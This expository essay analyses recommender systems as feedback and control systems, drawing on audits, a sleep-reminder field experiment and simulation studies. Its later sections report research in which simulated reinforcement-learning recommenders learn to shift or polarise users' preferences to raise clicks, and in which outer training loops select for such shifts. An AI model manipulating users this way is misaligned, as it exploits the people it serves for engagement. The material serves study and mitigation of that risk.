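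A/B tests resemble the worked example most closely, because the company tries two versions at once and moves towards the better one. They compare versions with each other rather than with a fixed level, so they did not meet the original conditions, but they can if the controlled quantity is the slope. The error is then the advantage of a new version over the current one, and adopting the new version removes it. The reference value is a state in which no candidate does better than the current version. This works only if staff keep proposing changes in useful directions and adopting the winners.

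Tan and colleagues assume that outside disturbances are unrelated to the wobble, because otherwise the controller may infer the wrong direction. Running both versions at the same time helps meet this assumption. Suppose instead that a company at *x* = 0 tries −0.5 on a rainy day and gets 47.75 minutes, then tries 0.5 on a sunny day, when everyone watches 10 minutes less, and gets 43.75. The slope appears to be −4, so the company cuts the cooking videos that users would have liked more of.

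These processes resemble extremum seeking, but De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) point out in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* that designers of recommender algorithms have not traditionally treated the task as a control problem. Tests are therefore needed to establish whether a particular platform climbs a slope, and which one.

### A disturbance test for maximisers

Powers's test detects quantities that a system keeps steady, and a maximiser can fail it completely. For instance, a reminder that sends users to bed earlier may cut viewing by about 20 minutes whatever the feed contains. The feed that got the most viewing before the reminder would then still get the most, so the maximiser would carry on as before, just as a feed that never responds to anything would.

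The experimenter should therefore change both the level and which action is best. The table below compares three systems that start at *x* = 3 with 60 minutes of viewing.

| Disturbance | Maximiser | Regulator set to 60 | Fixed feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing falls by 20 minutes at every *x* | Stays at 3 | Acts | Stays at 3 |
| The best *x* moves to 5 | Moves to 5 | Acts, because viewing drops to 56 | Stays at 3 |
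| The best *x* moves to 5 and viewing rises by 4 minutes at every *x* | Moves to 5 | Does nothing, because viewing is still 60 | Stays at 3 |

The last disturbance identifies the maximiser. Viewing at *x* = 3 has not changed, so the regulator has no error to correct. Viewing at *x* = 5 would now be 64 minutes, and only the maximiser moves there. The first disturbance then distinguishes the regulator from the fixed feed, because the fixed feed does not respond to it and the regulator does.

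On a real platform, an experimenter could approximate this by asking volunteers to change which videos they watch to the end, while keeping their total viewing time about the same. Testing between two possible goals requires a disturbance that changes the best mix of videos for only one of them. For example, to find out whether a feed adjusts its mix to increase clicks or minutes watched, volunteers could start clicking on a new kind of video and closing it immediately. This would change which mix gets the most clicks without changing which gets the most minutes.

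Extremum seeking averages out brief disturbances unrelated to its probing and follows slow changes in the position of the peak, so a one-day change might have no effect on a process that takes weeks. A large change can also mislead the experimenter if it leaves the system at a lower local peak. The experimenter also has to record what the feed showed, because users can adapt. If they get used to the old mix and their favourite value of *x* drifts back from 5 to 3, viewing will recover from 56 minutes to 60 even though the feed never changed.

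### Self-reinforcing exposure

A recommender can also produce steep growth in one video's clicks without increasing overall engagement. Suppose two videos, A and B, are equally good, and each gets a click from one in ten viewers. By luck, A starts with 11 clicks and B with 9. Of the next 1,000 showings, the software gives 900 to the video with more past clicks and 100 to the other. A gains 90 clicks and B gains 10, bringing the totals to 101 and 19. After another round they are 191 and 29. Users clicked 100 times in each round, as they would have if the software had split the showings equally, even though A appears to be a hit.

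In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), one simulated shop ended up recommending only the 20 most popular products. Most of the recommenders in the study led individual customers to buy a wider variety of products but concentrated overall purchases on fewer products, which someone looking at a single customer's purchases would miss.

Users' interests can feed on themselves as well. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, model a user's interest in an item that the system keeps showing. In the simplest version,

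new interest = (1 + *k*) × old interest + *b*

If *k* is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −*b*/*k*. For example, with *k* = −0.5 and *b* = 1, interest that starts at 0 moves to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, approaching 2. If *k* is positive, −*b*/*k* is still a balance point, but interest moves away from it. With *k* = 0.5 and *b* = −1, interest that starts at 2.2 rises to 2.3, 2.45 and 2.675, while interest that starts at 1.8 falls to 1.7, 1.55 and 1.325. Jiang and colleagues call interest "degenerate" when it moves arbitrarily far from where it began.

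They then simulated a user and 100 items over 5,000 rounds, with five items shown in each round. Clicking or ignoring an item slightly changed the user's interest in it. Four of the five recommenders chose items using what they had learned from clicks or direct knowledge of the user, and each soon narrowed its choices to five items. The fifth picked items at random and did not narrow its choices, but it still pushed the user's interests towards extremes, though more slowly. Within the model, this is strong evidence that runaway interest does not require a system that pursues it. Among the remedies, continuous random exploration and a steadily growing supply of new items worked best.

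Rosenblueth and colleagues explicitly excluded growth of this kind. Positive feedback, they wrote, "adds to the input signals, it does not correct them". If video B had started with a lead of a few clicks, the software would have promoted it just as strongly as it promoted video A, so it was not protecting A's position. Nor is its goal to get more clicks. If B improves and now draws 12 clicks per 100 showings to A's 10, users click 102 times in a round while A is in the lead. Swapping the two videos' shares of the showings would raise this to 118, but the rule does not swap them, because it counts total clicks and A gets most of the showings.

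Runaway growth can look like error correction. De Pasquale and colleagues describe users whose interest in a topic lies between 0 and 1. The software shows content at position 1 to users above 0.5 and content at position 0 to the rest, and each user moves a fixed fraction of the way towards what they see. If that fraction is a tenth, a user at 0.6 moves to 0.64 and then 0.676. The distance from 1 shrinks by a tenth each time, as if the software were steering the user there. But if a conversation with a friend lowers the user's interest to 0.45, the software starts pushing it towards 0, so it does not protect either end against disturbances. It also does not consistently produce engagement, because De Pasquale and colleagues take engagement to be proportional to the user's interest multiplied by the position of the content, which is zero for everyone who sees content at 0.

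### Does every hill-climbing process have a purpose?

If climbing a slope is enough to count as having a purpose, the definition may again include far too much. A marble in a bowl rolls down the slope and comes to rest where the slope is zero. It would also pass the redesigned test, because tilting the bowl moves the lowest point and the marble follows.

The best reply, which also worked for the pendulum, is that an extremum-seeking controller acts on a measurement of the slope, whereas the bowl's slope pushes the marble directly. A false measurement can send the controller the wrong way, as the sunny day did to the company in the example.

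This reply still counts some very simple things as purposeful. *E-coli reorganization principle* (Powers, 2003) describes how the bacterium *E. coli* finds food although it cannot steer. It swims in a straight line, tumbles, and sets off in a random new direction. It tumbles later if it senses that the concentration of food is rising. If it swims for three seconds towards the food and one second away from it, each pair of runs brings it two seconds' swimming closer. In Powers's computer version, people can only press a key to send a dot in a random direction, yet on average they reach a target at least half as fast as they would by steering straight there.

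The bacterium has no target concentration, but its behaviour depends on a signal. If Powers's description is right, an experimenter who steadily added food to the whole dish would make it delay tumbling, even though no direction was better than any other. Calling the bacterium purposeful is also broadly consistent with the original essay. Rosenblueth and colleagues had already classed as purposeful the amoeba that follows a source and the bloodhound that judges distance by the strength of a scent, though neither needs a preset signal strength at which to stop.

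People already run a crude version of the false-signal experiment on recommenders. De Pasquale and colleagues note that the rewards for early engagement help explain why people use click farms and bots to simulate it. Fake clicks change the platform's records without changing what real users enjoy, like the warm hand on the thermostat's sensor. If the feed then promotes the video that received them, its ranking depends on recorded clicks. But this alone does not show that the feed adjusts its choices to increase clicks, because fake clicks would also affect the rule that favoured video A. To distinguish that rule from a feed that adjusts, an experimenter would have to make B the better video and see whether the feed switched to it.

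## What happened when live recommenders were disturbed

Outsiders can seldom change how a platform ranks videos, so the most informative experiment of this kind comes from a platform that changed its own ranking. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video apps, with more than 400 million daily users, promoted videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, found that the campaign increased late-night use of the app.

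### The sleep-reminder experiment

Twenty-eight celebrities, including actors, singers and a pianist, recorded the videos, which generally lasted less than 30 seconds. They told viewers, as if talking to a friend, that it was time to sleep. The platform randomly assigned 10 per cent of its registered users to a treatment group and the rest to a control group.

Much like X's software, the platform's software ranks videos by weighted predictions of what users will do. From 29 April to 6 May, between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a fixed bonus to the scores of the reminder videos for treated users only. The bonus made a reminder more likely to appear but did not guarantee it, and it ended for each user once one had appeared. A typical user's feed contains about 400 videos a day, so the bonus directly changed a tiny part of what treated users saw.

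Luo and colleagues followed 100,000 users from each group who had used the app on the first day. Reminders appeared in the feeds of 18.48 per cent of the treated users. They also appeared for 2.26 per cent of the control group, because the videos could still rank highly without the bonus. During the campaign, the treated group spent 14.75 per cent more time in the app between 1 and 5 a.m. than the control group, and 2.18 per cent more time overall.

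Those averages include the many treated users who never saw a reminder. If the bonus worked only by putting a reminder in the feed, it must have raised night use by about 93 per cent among the people it reached. That is a very large effect for one short video, and Luo and colleagues also describe their results as unusually large for so small a change to the feed.

The effect also continued after the bonus ended. The table shows how much more the treated group used the app. It is based on weekly totals, which give slightly different figures for the campaign itself.

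| Week | Night use | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign | +13.82% | +2.07% |
| 1 week after | +6.93% | +0.86% |
| 4 weeks after | +4.95% | +0.94% |
| 6 weeks after | +4.80% | +0.85% |
| 8 weeks after | +3.60% | No significant difference |

The evidence is much stronger for night use than for total use. In three of the first six weeks after the campaign, the difference in total use was significant only at the lenient 10 per cent level.

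### A taste the system had missed

Luo and colleagues explain the result as "forced exploration". Before the campaign, the system underestimated how much some users would enjoy celebrity videos, so it seldom showed them any. With so few chances to reveal their taste, those users gave too little evidence to change the ranking. The bonus caused the system to show them celebrity videos, and they responded. The system used their responses in its next update, and removing the bonus did not undo that update.

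In their model, the system does nothing while its estimate of a user's taste stays within an "inaction zone" around the current policy. Suppose a user would like celebrity videos to fill 30 per cent of the feed, but the system's estimate is 10 per cent. Updates are costly, so the system changes the feed only if its estimate moves by more than 5 points. New evidence moves the estimate by

*ω* × (true preference − old estimate)

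where *ω* is the weight of the new evidence relative to all the evidence. If routine viewing gives an *ω* of 0.1, the estimate moves by 2 points and the feed stays the same. If the bonus raises *ω* to 0.5, the estimate moves by 10 points and the feed goes to 20 per cent celebrity videos. The model measures the match between feed and user as 1 minus the squared distance between them, so the match improves from 0.96 to 0.99, and viewing rises with it.

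Over the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of games videos in treated users' real feeds was 3.89 per cent larger than in the control group's, and the share of anime was 2.45 per cent larger. The share of videos about books was 2.41 per cent smaller, and the share about cars was 1.79 per cent smaller. Across 38 categories, those that had tended to appear in the same feeds as celebrity videos before the experiment generally gained the most.

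These are small changes to small shares. Games, for instance, went from 3.92 to about 4.07 per cent of the feed. Celebrity entertainment grew by only 0.58 per cent, from 2.03 to about 2.04 per cent of the feed. This fits poorly with the explanation, because the system had supposedly learned to show celebrity videos.

### Checks against other explanations

The bonus applied only at night, so it should not have affected people who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. during the campaign. Luo and colleagues found no effect on these people, or on live streams, which the short-video ranking does not select. If the celebrities had simply made people fonder of the app, live streams should have gained viewers too.

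The rise in viewing lasted for weeks after the promotion ended, which is too long for novelty to explain. Advertising is a more plausible alternative explanation, because the reminders could have advertised celebrities and anything related to them. To test this, Luo and colleagues measured what the system recommended separately from the fraction of those recommendations that users played. Recommendations shifted towards categories related to celebrity videos. The fraction that users played rose in nearly every category, with no clear tendency towards larger rises in the related ones. Luo and colleagues conclude that the system's recommendations changed in a way that advertising alone would not explain.

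That conclusion is plausible, but the test is weaker than it looks. One trend was statistically significant and the other was not, but that does not show that the two trends differ. The category shares also come from daily totals. If people watch more games and anime at 3 a.m. than at noon, a lasting habit of staying up late would shift the daily mix even if the ranking policy never changed.

Luo and colleagues also divided users into five groups by how many celebrity videos the system had been recommending to them. In the campaign week, the share of such videos rose most in the third group, by 1.71 per cent, and did not rise in the top group. This fits the idea that the system had most to learn about people with a moderate interest, but none of the other groups differed significantly from the top one.

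It is also unclear how the system learned so much from so little evidence. If it learned about each user separately, it had only a single boosted video to learn from. If it pooled the evidence from all treated users, the control group's feeds should have improved too, which would have shrunk the difference between the groups. Luo and colleagues accept that some pooling probably occurred, so they treat their estimates as a lower bound.

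Other experiments give the general idea mixed support. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) describes three months of tests on another very large short-video platform. Deliberately showing videos that the system was unsure about surfaced more new and obscure material, which improved users' experience in the long term. *PIE* (2023) found no significant effect of exploration on video consumption or on how many users returned. It also included a group, missing from the sleep-reminder experiment, that saw exploratory videos while the recommender learned nothing from their reactions. With such a group, the sleep-reminder experiment would have shown directly whether its effect depended on learning.

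### A disturbance that became a probe

The experiment cannot show that the system cancelled out a fall in night use, because nobody knows how much the reminders would have reduced it under a fixed ranking, which is the baseline a disturbance test needs. Night use was already up in the campaign week. The only sign of a reduction was among people who had not used the app at night the week before the campaign. Their night use was about 2.4 per cent lower than in the control group, a difference significant only at the 10 per cent level.

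The result counts against the idea that the system was a regulator holding night use at its old level, because such a system would have reduced night use once it rose. Night use did drift back towards the control group's level, but the changes to the feed did not shrink in the same way. The extra share for games, for example, was on average as large in the eight weeks after the campaign as during it. The drift was therefore probably not caused by the feed returning to its former state.

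The result fits a maximiser better. The campaign acted like the perturbation in extremum-seeking control. It showed some users a slightly different mix, they watched more, and the system apparently moved towards that mix. But a good hill-climbing controller would have tried that mix on its own. According to Luo and colleagues, the system had stayed below the peak until staff disturbed it with a campaign meant to reduce night use.

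A system that only corrects its predictions and sorts videos by them could have produced the same result. Better predictions about celebrity videos would have raised viewing even if no part of the software tracked total viewing. The experiment is good evidence that a recommender can cause an attempt to reduce engagement to increase it instead, but much weaker evidence that the recommender was adjusting its recommendations to keep engagement up.

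### Feeds that users try to steer

Users also disturb recommenders when they tell a feed to stop showing them something. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested TikTok's response with automated accounts. Each account searched for a topic, watched 25 of the results, and then scrolled through 200 videos in its feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. Cooking reached 44.5 per cent of the feed, compared with 8.5 per cent for an account that skipped everything. Sports betting also reached 44.5 per cent and fitness 38 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent each for accounts without that interest.

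The researchers then copied the accounts by resending the data that the originals had sent to TikTok, so that they could treat accounts with identical histories differently. In a test with cooking, the topic made up 30.5 per cent of the next 200 videos for copies that kept watching it, 16 per cent for copies that skipped it, and 4.75 per cent for copies that marked it "not interested". The last figure was not significantly different from that of an account with no interest in cooking. In 15 further runs across the three topics, the "not interested" button worked better than skipping in ten, and there was no significant difference in the other five.

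The accounts that pressed the button watched each video on the topic first. A feed based only on watch time should have kept showing them cooking videos, so TikTok's software must also give weight to the button. The system could still be pursuing engagement over a longer period, because people who keep seeing videos they have rejected may leave.

Next, some accounts stopped objecting and started watching the topic again. Kaplan and colleagues counted a "relapse" if such an account then received significantly more videos on the topic than a matching account that kept objecting.

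| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?* (2026) reports that rejected topics may return within minutes. The accounts had begun watching the topic again, and any system that predicts what people will watch would have brought it back, so its return does not show that the feed was defending its content against the user. To test whether a feed returns to its old content by itself, an experimenter would need accounts that stop pressing "Not Interested" without starting to watch the topic again. Kaplan and colleagues found a way to fetch the next 200 videos without sending TikTok any sign of whether the account watched them, which would suit this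 test, but they used it only to check that their copies worked.

Earlier audits of YouTube gave very different results. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, ran 140 automated accounts in August 2022. Each watched 40 videos on one of four topics, then made 40 attempts to remove that topic, all by the same method. "Not interested" worked best, removing 88 per cent of the unwanted recommendations on the home page. Among accounts that watched videos criticising religion, the topic's share rose from about 11 per cent to 42 per cent after watching, then fell to 2 per cent, below its starting level. Accounts that only refreshed the page saw no significant change. No method significantly altered the recommendations beside a video while it plays.

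Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, studied real users in the same year. Volunteers installed a "Stop Recommending" button, and Mozilla randomly assigned which signal, if any, the button sent to YouTube. Lodewick (2022), in *YouTube's 'dislike' button doesn't stop you from seeing videos you don't want*, reports success rates of 43 per cent for "don't recommend channel" and 11 per cent for "not interested". Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* adds that the controls' effect did not change significantly over time after the user pressed the button, which is evidence against the feed gradually restoring what people reject.

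The two studies measured different things, which may explain part of the gap between 88 and 11 per cent. Liu and colleagues counted videos on a whole topic, while Mozilla looked for videos similar to one the user had rejected. The automated accounts also objected to the same topic repeatedly, whereas Mozilla's volunteers could reject one video and then watch others like it, which would give YouTube conflicting evidence about what they wanted.

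A feed may also respond weakly because the button has little connection to the ranking, so a weak response is poor evidence that something is opposing the user. *Shape Your Feed* (2026) reports a live test of buttons that let users say what they want changed. The buttons alone attracted clicks but did not significantly improve the feed. Users gave less negative feedback when the platform added software that blocked videos matching their stated dislikes. *Can We Steer the Black-Box?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used automated users in simulations to steer recommenders towards chosen items. After 200 rounds, they had reached only about 55 per cent of the items, apparently because the recommenders had too little information to connect the rest with anything the users did.

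All these figures may soon be out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits of the platform were hard to reproduce and that their findings held only briefly.

### The user as a rival controller

Unlike automated accounts, which follow a script, real users can regulate their own behaviour. Someone who wants to be asleep by midnight may close the app at 11.45 whether the feed is dull or gripping. The platform's records would then show steady viewing, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that the recommender was keeping it steady.

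Suppose a user wants to watch for 60 minutes a day and cuts any excess by half each day, while changes to the feed add 5 minutes a day. Viewing settles at 70 minutes, where the user's 5-minute correction cancels the feed's push. The platform is pushing viewing up and the user is holding it down, but the result looks as if the platform has a target of 70. If engineers froze the feed so that it stopped adding minutes, viewing would fall to 65, then 62.5, and approach 60.

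More generally, an experimenter can find out which party is in control by preventing one of them from responding. If viewing recovers after a disturbance, such as an outage that cuts it by 20 minutes, the experimenter could repeat the disturbance under each of the following conditions.

| Condition | If the user controls viewing | If the recommender controls viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers freeze the recommender | Viewing still recovers | Viewing does not recover |
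| A script with no time limit replaces the user | Viewing does not recover | Viewing still recovers |
| The app hides the time from the user | Recovery gets worse | Recovery stays the same |
| Engineers withhold new viewing records from the recommender | Recovery stays the same | Recovery gets worse |

The last two conditions apply Powers's point that a control system has to sense what it controls. They would work imperfectly, since a user can look at another clock or feel tired. Both parties may also be controlling viewing, in which case stopping either one would weaken the recovery without ending it.

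Researchers have already replaced users in this way to study what people watch, though not how long they watch. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) compares bots that copied real people's viewing with bots that followed YouTube's recommendations by fixed rules. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan material, and the difference was largest for bots based on heavy viewers of partisan material. In this study, users' own choices seem to have kept partisan viewing high, while the recommender reduced it.

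However, users do not always hold their viewing habits steady. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) summarises a 2024 field experiment in which Yu and colleagues nudged YouTube's algorithm to recommend more news. The share of news rose by 11.99 percentage points in people's feeds and by 16.29 points in what they watched. People trying to keep their share of news constant would have ignored the extra videos.

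The sleep-reminder experiment does not show whether its users were controlling their total time. Eight weeks after the campaign, the treated group still used the app more at night but no longer used it significantly more overall. They may have made up for late nights by watching less during the day, or their total use may not have returned to normal. The best estimate of their total use was still 0.38 per cent above the control group's, with a margin of error from about 0.6 per cent below the control group's to 1.3 per cent above it, which includes the increases of earlier weeks. To test for control by users, the platform could have frozen the ranking for some of the treated group after the campaign and checked whether their daytime use fell as their night use rose.

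## Changing the user as a means to engagement: incentives and simulations

The torpedo in the 1943 essay chases a ship that may turn away. It reduces its error by changing its own course, and it cannot make the ship easier to hit. A recommender, however, can change what people like through what it shows them. If users get used to a mix of videos that did not suit them at first, their viewing can recover without any change to the feed.

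A preference shift is a change in what a user wants or likes, whatever its cause. Some shifts make users easier to predict. If someone picks football or cooking at random each evening, no recommender can put the right topic first more than half the time. If that person comes to pick football nine evenings in ten, a recommender that always leads with football will be right 90 per cent of the time.

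Other shifts make users easier to satisfy. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) suggests that this could happen because a platform has more material for some tastes than for others, or because a strong taste for one thing produces more engagement than mild tastes for several. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) describes a similar effect in chatbots, which can suggest easy follow-up tasks and so make users less likely to attempt difficult ones. A chatbot that succeeds at 90 per cent of easy tasks and 40 per cent of difficult ones will succeed 65 per cent of the time if users bring equal numbers of each. If users cut the difficult ones to a fifth of the total, it will succeed 80 per cent of the time without having improved at either.

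A preference shift can be a side effect of recommendations the system would have made anyway. It can also be a means to engagement, if the system makes recommendations because the shift they cause will bring engagement later.

### When changing the user pays

A recommender that will interact with a user twice can either match the user's present taste or first show something the user likes less, which changes the taste into one the recommender can serve better. The table gives the expected engagement from each choice.

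| | First visit | Second visit | Total if the second visit counts fully | Total if it counts a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the user | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.625 |
| Shift the user | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.525 |

If *w* is the weight of the second visit, shifting pays when

0.3 + 0.9*w* > 0.5 + 0.5*w*

which means when *w* is above 0.5. A myopic recommender has a *w* of zero and matches the user. Kuaishou's system for bringing people back sooner discounts each later gap by only 5 per cent, so a system with the same patience would choose the shift here if it could discover it.

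The threshold falls with more visits. If the shifted user keeps giving 0.9 on every later visit, and each visit counts for *w* times the one before, the later gains add up to 0.4 × *w*/(1 − *w*). This exceeds the initial loss of 0.2 when *w* is above one third.

A myopic recommender can still shift users' tastes. If the shifting content earned 0.6 on the first visit instead of 0.3, a myopic system would choose it over 0.5, regardless of the later 0.9. An experimenter with a simulated user could distinguish this system from the planner in the original case by cutting the link between the first recommendation and the user's later taste, so that the second visit earns 0.5 whatever the system does. The planner would go back to matching the user, because shifting would now earn only 0.3 and then 0.5, while the myopic system would keep choosing the shifting content. This is a disturbance test applied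 to the effect of the system's actions rather than to the level of engagement.

The arithmetic also assumes that the 0.9 is already available to the system. A real learner would have to happen to recommend the content that shifts the user often enough, detect more engagement at a later visit, and attribute the increase to the right recommendation. An incentive can therefore exist without affecting what the system does.

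### Hidden incentives and an outer training loop

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study when learners act on incentives to cause auto-induced distributional shift, which is a change in an algorithm's incoming data caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. A recommender, for example, may change who uses the platform or what existing users like. Such a shift can be welcome, as when a collision alarm makes drivers brake and so prevents the crashes it predicts.

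Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. The incentive is revealed to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would learn the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise, it is hidden. A learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. In the two-visit example, the incentive to shift the user is hidden from a myopic system but revealed to a planner, which may still fail to pursue it because it lacks data.

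When a learner doesn't pursue an incentive, it is hard to tell whether the incentive was hidden from it or the learner was too weak to act on it. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two "unit tests", which are simple enough that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so zero is the best immediate prediction for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first loses all its randomness in the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives an average squared error of 2 per round. Predicting just over 0.5 for the second raises that number's error to about 1.25 but eliminates the first number's error in the next round. A learner that does this fails the test, because it has made its task easier instead of predicting better.

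In the other test, the learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting adds half a point to the current reward but subtracts a full point from the next one. A learner that always defects gets −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. The designers want a learner that considers only the present reward, so they count cooperation as failure.

Ordinary learners passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer training loop, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. It also randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The learners were still myopic and the measure of performance was the same, but large populations now often failed. Failure was more common when selection happened more frequently.

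One reason is that the outer loop measures results over a longer period than the learners do, but learners failed even when selection followed every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that is cooperating now probably also cooperated a moment ago, so it tends to have a high score when the outer loop selects. A similar correlation can mislead a learner with no outer loop. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs, even though it gave no weight to future rewards. Setting the weight of later rewards to zero evidently doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour.

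A/B testing also creates an outer loop, because companies keep whichever version of a recommender scores better over a week or more. A version that happened to make its users easier to please would have an advantage, even if its ranking model predicted only the next click. Krueger and colleagues did not test this, and a platform's experiments involve far fewer rounds of selection than their simulations. Still, one cannot rule out selection for preference shifts from a description of the ranking model alone.

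The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that if a learner gives up reward now for more later, another learner receives the later reward. With context swapping, the results of both tests were close to those without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten with selection at every step, which still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

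Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. At each step, it was given one type of user and chose the top article. Users who liked that article became more likely to return, and every user became more interested in its topic. An outer loop that selected among 20 recommenders every ten steps improved accuracy faster but also changed users' interests more. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually dominated the platform.

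A more accurate recommender might shift users' interests further just because it repeats the topics they like, so Krueger and colleagues compared systems at equal accuracy. The outer loop produced less shift than plain training below 60 per cent accuracy, and more above it. This is reasonable evidence that selection favoured the shift itself, at least among the more accurate recommenders. Context swapping did not work in this simulation.

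### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use a causal influence diagram to look for the incentive. In these diagrams, squares represent a system's decisions, circles represent facts about the world, and diamonds represent rewards. Arrows into circles and diamonds show what affects them, and arrows into squares show what the system knows when it decides.

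They argue that the diagram needs a circle for the user's real interests, which the system cannot observe, as well as the platform's records. Suppose Alice and Bob have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because his friends were in the photographs. The platform's records of the two are identical, but Alice is more likely than Bob to click on an article about national politics.

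Once the circle is there, a path runs from a recommendation to the user's interests, then to later clicks, and finally to the reward. This path gives the system an "instrumental control incentive" over the user's interests, because influencing them could change its reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" if some influence would actually raise the expected reward. A system exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, its learned policy makes a different recommendation than it would have made had it trained in a world where recommendations did not affect preferences. Cutting the link in the two-visit example makes the same comparison.

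User tampering changes how users respond to recommendations, whereas reward tampering interferes with the function that scores the system. A recommender that polarises its users still gets one point per click. The difference matters because several remedies for reward tampering require that the system's records contain no information about the hidden quantity it might tamper with. A recommender cannot meet that requirement because it learns from clicks, which depend on what people like.

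Kasirzadeh and Evans then simulated a recommender that offers a user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. The simulation had five types of user. A "strong left" user, for instance, began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking a centrist or a right-wing one. When a left-wing user received a right-wing article, the simulation multiplied the user's chance of clicking left-wing articles by a random factor averaging more than 1, up to a ceiling of 75 per cent. Left-wing articles likewise raised right-wing users' chance of clicking right-wing articles, while centrist users did not change. The rule simplifies an effect that researchers had reported among social media users.

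Suppose the factor is always 1.1. A recommender that shows the strong left user only left-wing articles gets 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. If it begins with seven right-wing articles instead, those bring only 0.7 clicks on average, but they raise the user's chance of clicking left-wing articles to the ceiling. The remaining 23 articles, all left-wing, then bring an average of 17.25 clicks, for a total of about 18.

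The recommender learned by Q-learning, with each reward counting for 0.999 as much as the one before. Kasirzadeh and Evans ran the finished policy 10,000 times on each type of user. With left-wing users, it used most of the first quarter of the articles to test their response to left-wing and centrist material, then showed them mainly right-wing articles in the second quarter and mainly left-wing ones in the second half. It did the opposite with right-wing users and showed centrists what they already liked. It used the same strategy on four new types of user not included in training.

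The middle phase is good evidence that the shift was a means and not a side effect. A right-wing article was a quarter as likely to be clicked as a left-wing one, so a system maximizing only the chance of the next click would not have shown so many once it had identified the user.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also report that a crude alternative earned similar rewards. It recommended articles at random for the first third of the run, then stuck to whichever source had done best. They take this as a sign that training leads to tampering even where other policies would do about as well. But about three of every ten random articles would come from the side the user opposed, so the alternative also polarised people by accident and then gained reward from it. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much reward a recommender could earn without changing users' opinions.

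### When the possibility is built in

An obvious objection is that these simulated users change because somebody programmed them to. If tampering is the best policy, an algorithm that reliably finds the best policy will tamper. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose plain Q-learning because, unlike the "deep" version based on neural networks that large platforms are more likely to use, it is mathematically guaranteed to approach the best policy. Their result then follows fairly directly from the rule about polarisation.

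They reply that they built the simulation to test for tampering, not to model polarisation faithfully. They accept that it shows a recommender can exploit tampering, but is weaker evidence of how this would look on a real platform. They recommend repeating the simulation with deep Q-learning, longer sessions, and users whose opinions also change for other reasons.

Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that users' interests shift "by construction" in their simulated recommender, but reply that the outer training loop increased the shift. This is a stronger answer because the users followed the same rules with and without that loop. The rules explain why interests shifted at all, but the difference between the two results must come from the outer loop.

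Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed their simulation so that reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate preferences, and that not every real setting will have this property. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, goes further by rewarding recommenders for influencing users' political beliefs. Sparr explores what somebody might do on purpose in future, and states that the thesis is not meant to prove that such tampering is happening or is even possible with current methods.

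How much this applies to real platforms depends largely on the size of the effect. Suppose each right-wing article raises the strong left user's interest in left-wing ones by a factor of 1.005 instead of 1.1. Ten of them would raise the chance of a click on a left-wing article from 40 to about 42 per cent. The recommender would lose 3 clicks by showing them and gain only 0.4 over the other 20 articles, so tampering would reduce total clicks. Over 1,000 articles, however, the same ten would gain it about 20 clicks. A typical feed on the app in the sleep-reminder experiment contained about 400 videos a day, so tampering could in principle increase clicks on a real platform even if its effects were weak. But the system would have to detect a change of two percentage points amid everything else that affects people's clicks, and connect it with articles it showed days earlier, which is much harder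 than what the simulated recommender had to do.

### Estimating shifts before deployment

Carroll and colleagues propose that companies estimate how a recommender would change its users before releasing it. A model is first trained to infer each user's current preferences from records of what people saw and chose, using an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices. The company can then simulate a new recommender by letting it make a recommendation, predicting the user's choice, adding that choice to the user's history and repeating the process.

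The company also has to decide which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues name some "safe shifts" that they trust not to be especially harmful, and treat large departures from these as suspicious, without trying to define good preferences. One safe shift is for the user's initial preferences to stay the same. Another is the change that would occur if the user saw random recommendations, which they call a "natural" preference shift.

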